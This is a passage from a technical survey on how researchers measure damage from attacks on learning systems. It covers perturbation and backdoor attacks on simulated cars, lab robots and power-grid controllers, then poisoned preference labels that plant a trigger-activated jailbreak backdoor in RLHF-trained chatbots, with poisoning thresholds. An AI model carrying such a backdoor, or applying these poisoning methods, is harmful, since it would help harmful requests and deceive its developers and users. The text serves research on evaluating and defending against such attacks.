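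The attackers above alter what the agent observes or the positions of objects. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) considers an adversary whose actions help determine the next state, such as another driver on the road. The agent must stay within its limit against the worst such adversary, and the paper gives separate guarantees for regret and constraint violations.

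### What a cost of 184 can mean

The constraint cost includes only the violations its designer thought to count. In the driving task of Fan and colleagues, each step above 10 km/h adds 1 to the cost, but a collision ends the episode without adding anything. Their attack raised the mean cost from 0.01 to 11.93 and hardly changed the reward, but a reader could not tell from either number whether the car had hit anything.

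Under the chosen rule, every violation counts the same, regardless of size. Reward in Car-Run is mainly distance covered, so the 11% rise suggests that the attacked car drove only about 11% faster. Its cost rose from almost nothing to 184 because it had been driving just below the speed limit and was now somewhat above it. A car at twice the speed limit would have had about the same cost. In the real world, an 11% increase in speed might be harmless or kill someone, depending on where the designer put the limit.

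Driving further below the limit makes such attacks much harder. Fan and colleagues found that cars trained with another algorithm, FOCOPS, earned 7% to 15% less because they drove more slowly, but had no violations under alterations of up to 0.10. At 0.20, their cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the faster car.

A designer could instead subtract a penalty for each violation from the reward and measure a single value loss. In Car-Run, any penalty above 0.35 would turn the attack's apparent benefit into a loss. Liu and colleagues report reward and violations separately because the right penalty is hard to choose and the combined number is hard to interpret. Separate reporting leaves the choice of penalty to the reader, but it doesn't show how severe the violations are, because the violation total counts a slight excess of speed and a dangerous one equally. Grading each violation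 by its likely consequences would help, and the theory allows it.

Averaging over episodes can also make a dangerous agent look safe. For example, a car that obeys every rule in 97.3% of episodes and speeds for 184 steps in the rest has a mean cost of about 5, which is within the limit. The same problem appears on a smaller scale in a real result. Under the attack that acts only in risky states, the Car-Run agents had a mean cost of 3.7, also within the limit, but a standard deviation of 7.65. Since costs can't be negative, a spread that large means at least one episode had a cost of 19 or more. Reporting the share of episodes above the limit and the mean cost of the worst few per cent would have shown how common such episodes were.

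## Cars and mobile robots: crashes in simulation and on hardware

An attacker probably wants a self-driving car to crash, so researchers who test driving policies in simulation often measure the collision rate, which is the share of drives that end in a crash. They also report how many steps the attacker altered, how much the car's actions changed, and the percentage change in value. A few researchers have also run tests on physical robots, where crashes are real but each trial takes much longer.

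### Why lost reward can miss a crash

Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, criticise earlier attacks on driving policies for aiming only to make the policy deviate or lose reward. Such attacks may only make a car brake or accelerate suddenly, which is uncomfortable and slows traffic without necessarily hurting anyone. They also point out that a car turning left across traffic is in serious danger only for the few seconds it spends in the junction, so altering its observations at other times does little except make the attack more likely to be detected.

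Ranking attacks by lost reward can even make slow driving look worse than a crash. In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) give their simulated car a reward at each step equal to its speed as a fraction of the maximum, minus 1 if it collides. A car that drives at half speed for the maximum of 30 steps has a return of 15, while a car that drives at full speed and crashes on the 20th step has a return of 19.

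### An attacker with four chances per drive

The 2025 experiment used SUMO, a traffic simulator, and two tasks: turning left at a junction without traffic lights, and merging onto a main road. The policy controls only the car's acceleration, and the car never exceeds 15 metres per second (54 km/h). At each step the policy receives the car's speed and heading, and the distance, angle, speed and direction of the six nearest vehicles, but no camera images.

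In the main comparison, the attacker could alter these numbers on at most four steps per drive, each by no more than 0.05. The attacker is itself a reinforcement learning agent, which decides at each step whether to attack and chooses a target acceleration for the car. A gradient method then uses the victim's network to find false readings that push the car towards that acceleration. The attacker receives a reward only when an alteration leads to a collision.

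Rewards this rare make learning difficult, so Fan and colleagues collected successful attacks by earlier attackers, trained an "expert" to imitate them, and penalised the new attacker for departing from the expert. The penalty shrinks as the new attacker improves, because the expert is not very good. Under the same limits, the expert caused crashes in only 16% of drives in the merging task.

The table gives the collision rate for three training algorithms, with the average number of attacked steps in brackets.

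| Victim and task | No attack | Attacker without expert | Attacker with expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, left turn | 2% | 54.7% (2.9) | 63.7% (3.1) |
| PPO, merging | 0% | 82.5% (2.8) | 82.5% (2.7) |
| SAC, left turn | 1% | 72.3% (2.8) | 81.2% (2.7) |
| SAC, merging | 1% | 69.8% (2.8) | 70.3% (3.0) |
| TD3, left turn | 1% | 39.2% (3.3) | 80.5% (2.9) |
| TD3, merging | 0% | 65.5% (2.5) | 56.0% (3.1) |

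Altering about three steps is enough to crash these cars in most drives. Fan and colleagues also claim that the expert raises the collision rate by over 10%. The average rises from 64.0% to 72.4%, a relative gain of 13%, but most of this comes from the left turn with TD3. In the other five rows, the average gain is 1.8 percentage points.

In that one row, the rate without the expert had a standard deviation of 23 points across training runs, so some of the five attackers probably learned very little. This variation matters less for assessing the car than for comparing training methods, because a real attacker could train five times and keep the best result.

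As with the Atari attacks, these rates are lower bounds on the worst case, as the expert's results show. When Fan and colleagues doubled the permitted size of each alteration, the expert's collision rate in the merging task fell from 16% to 8%. An attacker with the larger limit can still make every small alteration, so the best possible attack can't have become weaker, and the rate fell because the expert used the larger limit badly.

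### Crashes discounted by the number of attacks

To reward attackers for using few steps, both driving studies report an attack efficiency. With $C$ as the collision rate and $n$ as the average number of attacked steps, the 2025 version is

$$E=C\,e^{-0.05\,n}.$$

With a weight of 0.05, each extra attacked step lowers the score by about 5%. An attack with a collision rate of 90% and 10 attacked steps scores $0.9\times e^{-0.5}=0.55$. An attack with a collision rate of 60% and one attacked step scores $0.6\times e^{-0.05}=0.57$ and ranks higher, although it would cause 300 fewer crashes in 1,000 drives. With a weight below about 0.045, the order would be reversed. Fan and colleagues call the weight a custom coefficient and don't explain why they chose 0.05.

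We can interpret the formula by assuming that a monitor has a 4.9% chance of noticing each altered step, independently of the others, and prevents the crash if it notices one. Then $e^{-0.05n}$ is the chance that $n$ alterations go unnoticed, and $E$ is roughly the share of drives that end in a crash. Without such a monitor, the discount is unrelated to harm.

The formula hardly affects the table above, because an attacker limited to four steps can lose at most 18% of its score. It does reverse one close comparison, against SAC in the merging task, where the attacker with the expert has the higher collision rate but the lower efficiency (0.605, compared with 0.607 for the attacker without the expert). Both differences are too small to be meaningful.

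The discount matters much more when one attacker can alter any number of steps. Fan, Lei and colleagues report that, in most cases, their limited attack caused collisions in more than 90% of drives within three attacks, and that it was at least 130% more efficient than an unlimited one. At a weight of 0.05, an attack with a 90% collision rate and three attacked steps scores 0.77. An unlimited attack that crashed every car but altered 22 steps would score 0.33, so the limited attack would be rated 133% more efficient despite causing fewer crashes. As with the combined scores for Atari attacks, readers need to see the collision rate and the number of attacked steps separately.

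### What the collision rate leaves out

A collision rate counts a bump at walking pace and a crash at full speed equally. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car hits a stationary obstacle with 225 times as much energy at 15 metres per second as at 1 metre per second. An attack that raises the collision rate slightly but makes the car brake first might do less harm overall. The simulator already tracks every vehicle's speed, so reporting the average impact speed would take almost no extra work.

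The harm a crash does also depends on who is hit. The car in the 2025 study observes only other vehicles, and the attacker tries to make it collide with them. The study's collision rate therefore doesn't measure how an attack would affect pedestrians or cyclists, who could die in a collision that the occupants of two cars would survive without serious injury.

Researchers could also measure near misses by recording the smallest gap in each drive, or the shortest time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. Suppose two attacks each cause a crash in 60% of drives. In the remaining drives, the first leaves a gap of ten metres and the second a gap of ten centimetres. A small change in traffic could turn nearly all of the second attack's near misses into crashes. Rathbun and colleagues penalise near misses in the reward for their robot intersection. The robot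 loses 5 points for every step within 0.6 metres of the other robot, and 100 if they collide.

In the table above, the crash rate without an attack is at most 2%, so subtracting it changes little. But a 2% rate is far too high for a car that anyone could sell. A driver who crashed in 2% of left turns and made five a day would crash every ten days on average. Fan and colleagues trained each victim for only 14,000 steps, compared with 512,000 for each attacker, and a better-trained driver might be harder to crash.

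### A pattern beside the racetrack

Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, studied an attacker who can only place an object beside the road, which requires less access than rewriting the car's internal data. The car drives in a racing game that shows the track from above. The object is a grey rectangle of 25 by 30 pixels, fixed to the ground, and the attacker chooses its pattern to lead the car to a particular position off the track within 25 steps.

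To design the pattern, Buddareddygari and colleagues trained a network to predict how the scene changes after each action. They simulated the car's drive past the object, compared the predicted scenes with a picture of the outcome they wanted, and adjusted the pattern to reduce the difference, repeating this 1,000 times. The method requires full knowledge of the car's policy.

The damage was measured in two ways. The action error is the mean squared difference between the car's actions with and without the object. The change in value compares the rewards collected over the same 25 steps. Random patterns were tested as a control.

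| Track | Random pattern: action error | Random pattern: change in value | Designed pattern: action error | Designed pattern: change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.064 | 0% | 0.126 | −17.70% |
| Left turn | 0.069 | 0% | 0.138 | −32.26% |
| Right turn | 0.046 | −10.72% | 0.062 | −32.15% |

A random pattern on the left turn changed the car's actions more than the designed pattern did on the right turn, yet only the designed pattern reduced the value, by almost a third. The action error does not distinguish between a small steering error in the same direction for 25 steps, which can take a car off the road, and larger errors that alternate between left and right, which may cancel out.

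Neither measure shows whether the attack achieved its aim. On the straight track, the attacker wanted the car completely off the road, but it ended only partly off and facing the wrong way. The final distance from the target position would show this, and the share of the car's area outside the track would be easier for most readers to understand. The change in value is also measured only up to step 25, so it can't distinguish a car that swerves and recovers from one that keeps driving away from the track.

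The designed patterns were conspicuous, since each pixel could change by up to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the limit was 0.1, the action error on the straight track was 0.064, the same as for a random pattern. Moving the object away from the track and partly out of view also weakened the attack.

Buddareddygari and colleagues call this a physical attack because the object is part of the scene, but the scene is simulated. A camera on a real car would record the object from changing angles, in changing light and often behind other things.

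### Two robots on video

Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze, the backdoor that a malicious simulator implants during training, on physical robots. One policy controlled a Turtlebot2, a small wheeled robot that was meant to let another robot cross an intersection first. Another controlled a Fetch robot carrying a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. The trigger was a foam plus sign hung from the ceiling.

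Without the trigger, both robots completed their tasks. With it, the Turtlebot2 began to stop, then drove on and hit the other robot. The Fetch robot spun to the left, crashed into a wall and dropped the ball.

The videos show that a backdoor learned entirely in simulation can cause a physical crash, but they don't show how often it would. The success rates for these tasks, 92.3% at the intersection and 93.2% for the ball, come from the simulator, although their columns are headed "Real World Environments". The numerical results from hardware are velocity distributions recorded over two runs. Even if the trigger had worked in two out of two attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would extend down to 16%.

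The velocity distributions measure policy deviation, but they show an attack only if they include a velocity that the attack changes. The Fetch robot accelerated forwards whether or not the trigger was present, so monitoring only its forward speed would not have detected the attack. The attack was visible in its turning speed, because the robot turned almost exclusively to the left when the trigger was present.

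Rathbun and colleagues also made the physical rooms very similar to the simulated ones and surrounded them with flat walls to hide background objects. This was sensible for a first demonstration, but a foam sign in a busy restaurant would be a harder test.

### Success rates on a TurtleBot3

In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) counted successes over repeated trials on a physical robot. The robot, a TurtleBot3 Burger, uses a camera and a laser scanner to drive to a goal in a room with fixed obstacles. The trigger is a printed patch on the floor. The attacker can change the camera image but not the scanner readings, so the same patch appears with different readings each time.

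Their method, DGBA, therefore trains the robot on many versions of the patch made by an image generator. DGBA inserts these patches at the 5% of training steps with the largest estimated advantages, positive or negative. The table compares DGBA with three older methods. Clean success is the share of patch-free trials in which the robot reached the goal without a collision. Attack success is the share of trials in which the robot carried out the attacker's chosen behaviour after seeing the patch.

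| Method | PPO: clean success | PPO: attack success | TRPO: clean success | TRPO: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

TRPO stands for Trust Region Policy Optimization. The figures here are percentages of whole trials, whereas the success rates for backdoors in Atari games are percentages of single decisions, so the two aren't comparable.

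Huang and colleagues do not state how many trials they ran. If 83.5% is a simple share of trials, they ran at least 79, because no smaller number gives a percentage that rounds to 83.5%. With 80 trials per method, the 95% margins would be about 8 points for DGBA and 11 for BadRL, so the gap between the two with PPO would be too large to be chance. The differences in clean success between the four attacks would mean very little. For example, DGBA's lead over TrojDRL with PPO would be about three trials.

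The tables also don't report the spread between training runs, which can be large. In the ball-carrying simulation of Rathbun and colleagues, SleeperNets had an average success rate of 74.5% with a standard deviation of 49.4 points, so at least one run must have failed almost completely. If Huang and colleagues trained each method only once, more trials with the same network would not show how much the results vary between training runs.

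### Was the comparison fair?

Huang and colleagues' comparison with the older methods was fair in some respects, since all four attacks used the same network, the same 5% poisoning budget and the same random changes to the patch's size, brightness and perspective. But TrojDRL and SleeperNets normally work by altering rewards, which the study's stated rules forbid. Huang and colleagues do not explain how they adapted the older methods to these rules, or to a robot that chooses continuous speeds instead of discrete actions.

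DGBA seems to break the rule that the attacker can only insert triggers into the training data. After each normal training update, DGBA makes another update that pushes the robot's response to the patch directly towards the target speeds. An attacker would need control of the training program to do this. The extra update also gives DGBA an advantage over any method that can only influence the robot's actions through rewards.

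Huang and colleagues blame the older methods' low success rates on the variability of the real world. But they trained all the policies in a simulator and don't report how well the backdoors worked there, so readers can't tell whether the robot never learned a backdoor or learned one that failed on hardware. Rathbun and colleagues' adapted version of SleeperNets had success rates from 0% to 99.8% in simulation, depending on the task, so either explanation could account for its 21.3% on the TurtleBot3.

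Changing one part of DGBA at a time gives better evidence for the gap between simulation and hardware. Without the random changes to the patch during training, DGBA's attack success on the PPO robot fell from 83.5% to 56.7%. With a single fixed patch instead of many generated ones, it fell to 43.4%, below BadRL's. These comparisons suggest that a trigger has to work across a range of appearances to remain effective when it is printed and seen through a real camera.

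Huang and colleagues also do not report an attack success rate for the robot without a backdoor. A robot that steers around obstacles turns left and right anyway, so some trials might count as successes without any attack.

### When stopping counts as success

The attacker's four target behaviours were turning left, turning right, driving straight towards an obstacle, and stopping. Stopping in an empty room does little harm, but Huang and colleagues combine all four behaviours in one success rate, so we can't tell how many of the successful attacks ended in a collision.

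The robot's reward would not separate the harmless outcomes from the harmful ones either, because it is mostly a bonus for speed, with a penalty of 1 for a collision. A robot that stands still in front of the patch for a full episode of 500 steps earns 10, while one that drives straight at 90% of its maximum speed for 100 steps and then hits something earns more than 15.

The training environment records a collision when the laser scanner detects an obstacle within 16 centimetres, whether or not the robot touches it. The robot's top speed is 0.22 metres per second, so hitting something would rarely do much damage. The experiment is useful evidence about whether an attacker can take control of a physical robot. To estimate injuries from a heavier and faster machine, we would also need to know its mass, its speed and who is around it.

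### Buildings and power grids

The damage from attacks on electricity controllers is easier to express in practical units, such as kilowatt-hours or overloaded lines. Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked a controller that charges and discharges a home battery in CityLearn, a simulator that uses recorded data from Californian homes. They measured electricity consumption, the daily peak, and ramping, which is how sharply demand on the grid changes. They reported each as a ratio to the same building's performance without a learned controller.

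An attack designed to change the controller's action in any way succeeded at almost every step but had a relatively small effect on consumption, because charging a battery slightly faster or slower makes little difference. For a stronger attack, Broda-Milian and colleagues trained another agent to find the most wasteful action at each step and altered the observations to induce it. This more than tripled consumption, but the alterations were obvious. Their own method is designed only to make the controller discharge when it should charge, or the reverse. It had more than twice the effect of the first attack, with alterations of similar size.

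The harm from tripled consumption depends on how much electricity is involved. If a home normally draws 10 kWh a day from the grid, the attack adds 20 kWh, which costs the owner an extra $6 a day at 30 cents per kWh. The grid operator would not notice. Broda-Milian and colleagues say that a blackout would require an attack on many buildings or on one very large consumer, such as an industrial park. They cite a simulation based on the Polish grid in which an attacker who controlled less than 5% of the total load could cause cascading failures with good timing.

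*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) attacks an agent that controls a simulated power grid with 36 substations and 59 power lines, taken from the L2RPN competition. The agent reroutes power while an adversary disconnects lines. On the competition's scale, an unattacked agent that does nothing scores 0 and one that fully optimises the power flow scores 100.

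The adversary could attack only about a sixth of the lines, and the researchers excluded some whose loss would cause an immediate blackout. Excluding those lines is reasonable when comparing controllers, since no controller could have prevented those blackouts, but it means the results understate what an attacker could do to the whole grid.

*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) adds a count of survival steps, which measures how long the grid keeps running under attack. It also finds that attacks frequently push power flows and voltages outside their limits. An engineer can learn more from these quantities than from lost reward. But a count of violations has the same weakness as a constraint cost, because a line at 101% of its capacity counts as much as one at 150%.

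Survival time doesn't show how many people lose power. Grid engineers measure outages by the energy not served, which is the power cut off multiplied by the length of the outage. If an attack cuts off 200 megawatts for three hours, the energy not served is 600 megawatt-hours, whichever controller or reward the grid uses. Researchers could use this measure to compare attacks on different grids, which they can't do with returns.

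### From the laboratory to commercial use

All these rates apply only when the attacker already has the access the attack needs. The simulations don't estimate how often attackers would get that access. If an attack crashes a car in 80% of the drives it targets, but attackers manage to target only one drive in a million, it causes 0.8 crashes per million drives.

That second number depends on the system. Broda-Milian and colleagues note that some communication protocols widely used on North American power grids would let an intruder on the local network alter sensor readings in transit, which takes less access than seizing the controller. They also built an attack that needs only a record of the controller's past observations and actions, though it had to make larger alterations for a similar effect. To use the 2025 driving attack, an attacker would need the victim's neural network and a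 way to rewrite its readings within a fraction of a second.

No one appears to have reported a measured attack on a reinforcement learning controller in commercial operation, whether in a car, a robot, a building or a power grid. The robot crashes happened in laboratories, and the driving and electricity results come from simulators. The lack of reports is weak evidence that commercial systems are safe, because companies may not look for such attacks or may not publish what they find.

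Measuring the damage would also be harder outside the laboratory. In a simulator, a researcher can run the same traffic with and without the attack and measure the difference. Investigators can't rerun a real crash without the attack, so they would need a log of the observations the controller received, an independent record of what was there, and a copy of the policy to find out what it would have done with the correct readings. To learn whether the car would still have crashed, they would have to rebuild the scene in a simulator, and their answer would depend on that simulator's accuracy.

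## Language models trained on poisoned preferences: judging harmful output

A programmer can write down a reward for driving fast without crashing, but nobody has a formula for a good answer to any question a user might ask. Developers of language models therefore have annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce answers with high scores. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. With either method, a dishonest annotator can introduce false preferences by marking the worse answer, or someone can edit the stored labels.

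If we treat the prompt as the state and the answer as the action, poisoning preferences is a form of reward poisoning. But the attacker can only reverse the order of two answers and can't set their rewards, so the effect on the finished model is harder to predict. Researchers have looked for that effect in the reward model's rankings, the distance between policies and the harmfulness of the answers.

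### A backdoor planted by annotators

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator who wants a chatbot to comply with any harmful request that contains a secret trigger. They started from about 42,500 public comparisons in which people had marked the less harmful of two answers. In some of these, they added the trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels. They then ran the full RLHF process on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

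A reward model's accuracy is the share of test pairs in which it scores the human annotator's preferred answer higher. The table shows the accuracy of the smaller reward model, which Rando and Tramèr used to train all the chatbots, and whether the trigger worked after that training.

| Comparisons poisoned | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger | Trigger works in the chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
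| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, more strongly |

Without the trigger, the poisoned reward models were as accurate as the clean one, so an ordinary test would not have detected the poisoning. With the trigger, poisoning only 0.5% of the comparisons lowered the accuracy to 42.5%. If a reward model that agrees with people on 74% of pairs had its ranking completely reversed, it would still agree with them on the other 26%. At 5% poisoning the reversal was almost complete, so more poisoning could hardly lower the accuracy further.

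It took more poisoned data for the backdoor to work in the chatbots than in the reward model. The trigger began to work in both sizes of chatbot when poisoning rose from 4% to 5%, while the reward model's accuracy with the trigger fell only from 30.4% to 28.2%. With about 2,200 test pairs, a difference that small could be due to chance, so the reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to whether the backdoor would carry over to the chatbot.

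One reason may be that accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. Rando and Tramèr also measured the gap between the two scores and found that the reward models reversed the rankings by wider margins as the poisoning increased. The reinforcement learning stage used the same prompts as the comparisons, so with more poisoning the chatbot also trained on the trigger more often. With twice as much reinforcement learning, the attack succeeded at 3% poisoning, though less fully than at 5%.

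Rando and Tramèr tested the chatbots on 224 prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a reward model trained on clean data. They removed the trigger before scoring so that only the answers could affect the score. Leaving the trigger in and scoring with the poisoned reward model would have been the same mistake as calculating regret from poisoned rewards, because many of the harmful answers would have received high scores.

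Without the trigger, the average score did not fall as the poisoning increased. But the test prompts were mostly attempts to get harmful answers, so a good score shows only that the chatbot didn't help with them. In several published samples, chatbots poisoned at 10% responded to trigger-free prompts with only three dots. That response is harmless, but a user who wanted help with a letter would notice the problem at once if the chatbot responded the same way. To measure stealth, researchers also need to test ordinary requests and score the responses for helpfulness.

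These results are for small models from 2023, and the threshold may well be different for current ones. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the labels. They thought that poisoning 5% of the comparisons, about 2,100 here, might be impractical for a real attacker.

### Small average errors and large losses

A reward model's test accuracy is an average over a fixed set of answers. Reinforcement learning then changes which answers the language model gives, favouring those with the highest scores, including any that score highly by mistake. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) argues that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

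Suppose a language model has 1,000 possible answers to a prompt and gives each equally often. The 999 harmless answers have slightly different true rewards, all very close to 1, and the reward model scores them exactly right. The remaining answer is harmful and has a true reward of −10, but the reward model gives it 3. The average error is only 13/1,000 = 0.013, and the reward model ranks 99.8% of all pairs correctly. But a language model trained only to maximize the reward model's score will give the harmful answer every time, losing about 11 in true reward compared with a harmless answer.

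Developers usually limit this by adding a penalty for moving away from the original language model $\pi_0$. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the best policy for a reward model $r$ is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. The harmful answer scores about 2 points more than the others, so its odds become $e^{2/\beta}/999$. With $\beta=1$, the model gives it 0.7% of the time and the expected loss is about 0.08. With $\beta=0.2$, it gives it 96% of the time and the loss is about 10.5. The reward model and its average error are the same in both cases.

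An error in the reward model is weighted by how often the newly trained policy gives the affected answer, as with changed actions in the performance difference lemma. Testing the reward model on the old policy's answers therefore weights its errors by the wrong probabilities.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts the loss in practice. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, with a different share of labels flipped at random for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as flawed versions of it. Their measure of the result was

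$$\text{NDR}=\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the language model before tuning, $\pi$ is the one tuned on the flawed reward and $\pi^*$ the one tuned on the true reward. They call it the "normalised drop ratio", but it is really the share of the possible improvement that survives. If tuning on the true reward raises the average from 2 to 6 and tuning on the flawed reward raises it only to 3, the ratio is 0.25.

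The correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 when the reward model only picked the best of several answers, and 0.64 when Wen and colleagues trained the language model with PPO and no penalty for moving away from the original. Squaring these figures suggests that accuracy explains about 57% and 41% of the variation, so reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. With PPO, the rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.53 for safety prompts and only about 0.15 for mathematics.

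Random flips are also a milder test than targeted ones. If an attacker concentrates the flips on pairs that contain a trigger, accuracy on ordinary pairs stays the same and would not predict how the model answers when the trigger is present.

Even an accurate reward model can train a language model badly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a more accurate reward model can improve a language model much more slowly than a less accurate one when it gives the language model's initial answers nearly equal scores. A reward model that scores a good answer 0.501 and a bad one 0.500 ranks them correctly, but the difference is so small that the language model learns slowly from it.

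### Flipped labels without a reward model

DPO has no reward model to test, so researchers have to measure the policy itself. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) asked how many labels an attacker must flip to make the learner adopt a chosen target policy. They studied simplified policies in which a weighted sum of an answer's fixed features $\psi$, with weights $\theta$, determines its probability.

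For comparison $i$, let $\Delta\psi_i$ be the difference between the features of the two answers, and let the label $o_i$ be +1 if the annotator preferred the first answer and −1 otherwise. With a strength parameter $\beta$ and the original model's weights $\theta_\mu$, the DPO loss for the comparison is

$$\ell_i=-\log\sigma(z_i),\qquad z_i=o_i\,\beta\,\Delta\psi_i^\top(\theta-\theta_\mu),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training follows the gradient of this loss. The true label contributes $-o_i\beta\,\sigma(-z_i)\Delta\psi_i$ to the gradient, and the flipped label contributes $+o_i\beta\,\sigma(z_i)\Delta\psi_i$. Because $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, the flip changes the gradient by exactly $o_i\beta\Delta\psi_i$, whatever the current policy is. The attacker's problem is then to find a few of these fixed vectors that add up to the required total.

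This gives a lower bound on the attack cost. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient that the clean data would produce at the target policy, which the flips have to cancel. No feature list is longer than 1, so a single flip can contribute at most $2\beta$, and reaching the target exactly takes at least

$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert_2}{2\beta}$$

flips. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the gradient has length 2, the attacker needs at least ten. The loss is a sum over all comparisons, so for a fixed target the gradient usually grows in proportion to the data set, and the minimum number of flips grows with it. Yang and colleagues cite a related result by Nika and colleagues from 2025 for attackers who add false comparisons instead of flipping existing ones. The number they need also grows linearly with the original data. Studies should therefore report the share of the data altered as well as the number of comparisons.

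In one experiment, Yang and colleagues flipped 7 of 50 real comparisons. They measured the distance between policies by adding up the absolute differences in probability, which gives a value from 0 to 2 for a single prompt. The attacked policy was 0.224 from the clean policy and about 0.012 from the target. A distance of 0.224 is the difference between choosing between two answers at 50:50 and at about 61:39, which is a modest change for an attack on 14% of the labels.

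The closeness to the target is less impressive than it looks, because the target was certain to be reachable. Yang and colleagues had picked seven labels at random and defined the target as the policy that results from flipping them. The distance from the target hardly changed across settings in which their method missed many of these labels. They explain that, with so little data, different flips can lead to similar policies. A comparison with seven randomly chosen flips would have shown how much the choice of labels matters.

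Nothing in the experiment made the target harmful, and there was no generated text to judge because the policy was fitted to stored pairs of answers. Moving 11% of the probability from one polite greeting to another gives the same distance as moving it from a refusal to dangerous instructions, so someone has to read the answers to tell the two changes apart.

### What a success rate estimates

Researchers who judge a language model's answers usually report an attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of such rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat an observed rate as an estimate of a probability that the researcher should define beforehand, much as the survival rate in a medical trial estimates the rate for a wider group of patients.

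The definition needs a true criterion $s$, which is 1 if a response really is undesirable and 0 if it isn't. It also needs a distribution $\mathcal D$ of harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and can do. If the system $L$ gives one response $L(P)$ to each request $P$, the quantity of interest is

$$\alpha=\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal D}\big[s(L(P);P)=1\big].$$

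Nobody can apply the true criterion to every response, so researchers use a sample of requests and a judge $J$, which may be a person, a keyword search or another language model.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would violate it, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, requires that each observed rate accurately measure the probability it is meant to estimate.

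Their argument concerns attacks made through prompts, and they exclude attacks through fine-tuning or access to a model's weights because these need a different set-up. Extending the argument to poisoned training seems natural, but the definition of $\alpha$ has to change. The system $L$ now comes from a random training process, so the probability should also be averaged over training runs. The conditions should include the share of comparisons flipped and whether the test prompts contain the trigger.

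### One try or fifty

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, independently on each try. If researchers request one answer per prompt, the success rate is 5%. If they request 50 and count the prompt as a success when any of them is harmful, the rate is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{50}=0.92.$$

Both figures are correct for the same model, but they estimate different probabilities. If a paper reported 92% for its own attack and 5% for a rival's, the two attacks could still be equally effective.

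We can't convert one rate into the other without knowing how the chance of a harmful answer varies between prompts. The 92% assumes that every prompt has the same 5% chance. If the model instead always gives a harmful answer to 5% of the prompts and never to the rest, both the one-try rate and the 50-try rate are 5%. When Chouldechova and colleagues changed the settings for sampling answers from Llama 2, the one-try rate stayed at about 20% over most of the range, while the rate with 49 tries rose substantially. The average chance had hardly changed, but more prompts had moved from almost no chance of a harmful answer to a small one.

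They also found published comparisons that mixed the two rates. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack on a Llama 2 model, with 392 answers allowed per prompt, and 31% for an older attack, with only one allowed. In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent a Llama 2 model 160 unaltered requests 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best attack in a large comparison by Chu and colleagues had reached 88%, with about 50 tries and a different judge. Without the 83% baseline, readers might have credited the attack with nearly all of that 88%.

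The right number of tries depends on the threat. If a model controls something irreversible, such as a payment, only the first answer matters. The rate over many tries matters when a patient attacker can ask again and recognise a useful answer.

Rando and Tramèr tested one answer per prompt, generated by choosing the most likely next piece of text at each step. This avoids inflating the result but can miss a weak backdoor. If 4% poisoning had made the model produce harmful answers 5% of the time under random sampling, their test might have found none, while an attacker with 50 tries per prompt would have succeeded with most prompts.

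### Judges that make different mistakes

Even with the same number of tries, a judge's errors can create a difference between two equally safe systems. Let TPR be the share of truly harmful answers that the judge marks as harmful, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmful by mistake. For one try per prompt, the expected success rate is

$$\mathbb E[\text{ASR}]=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

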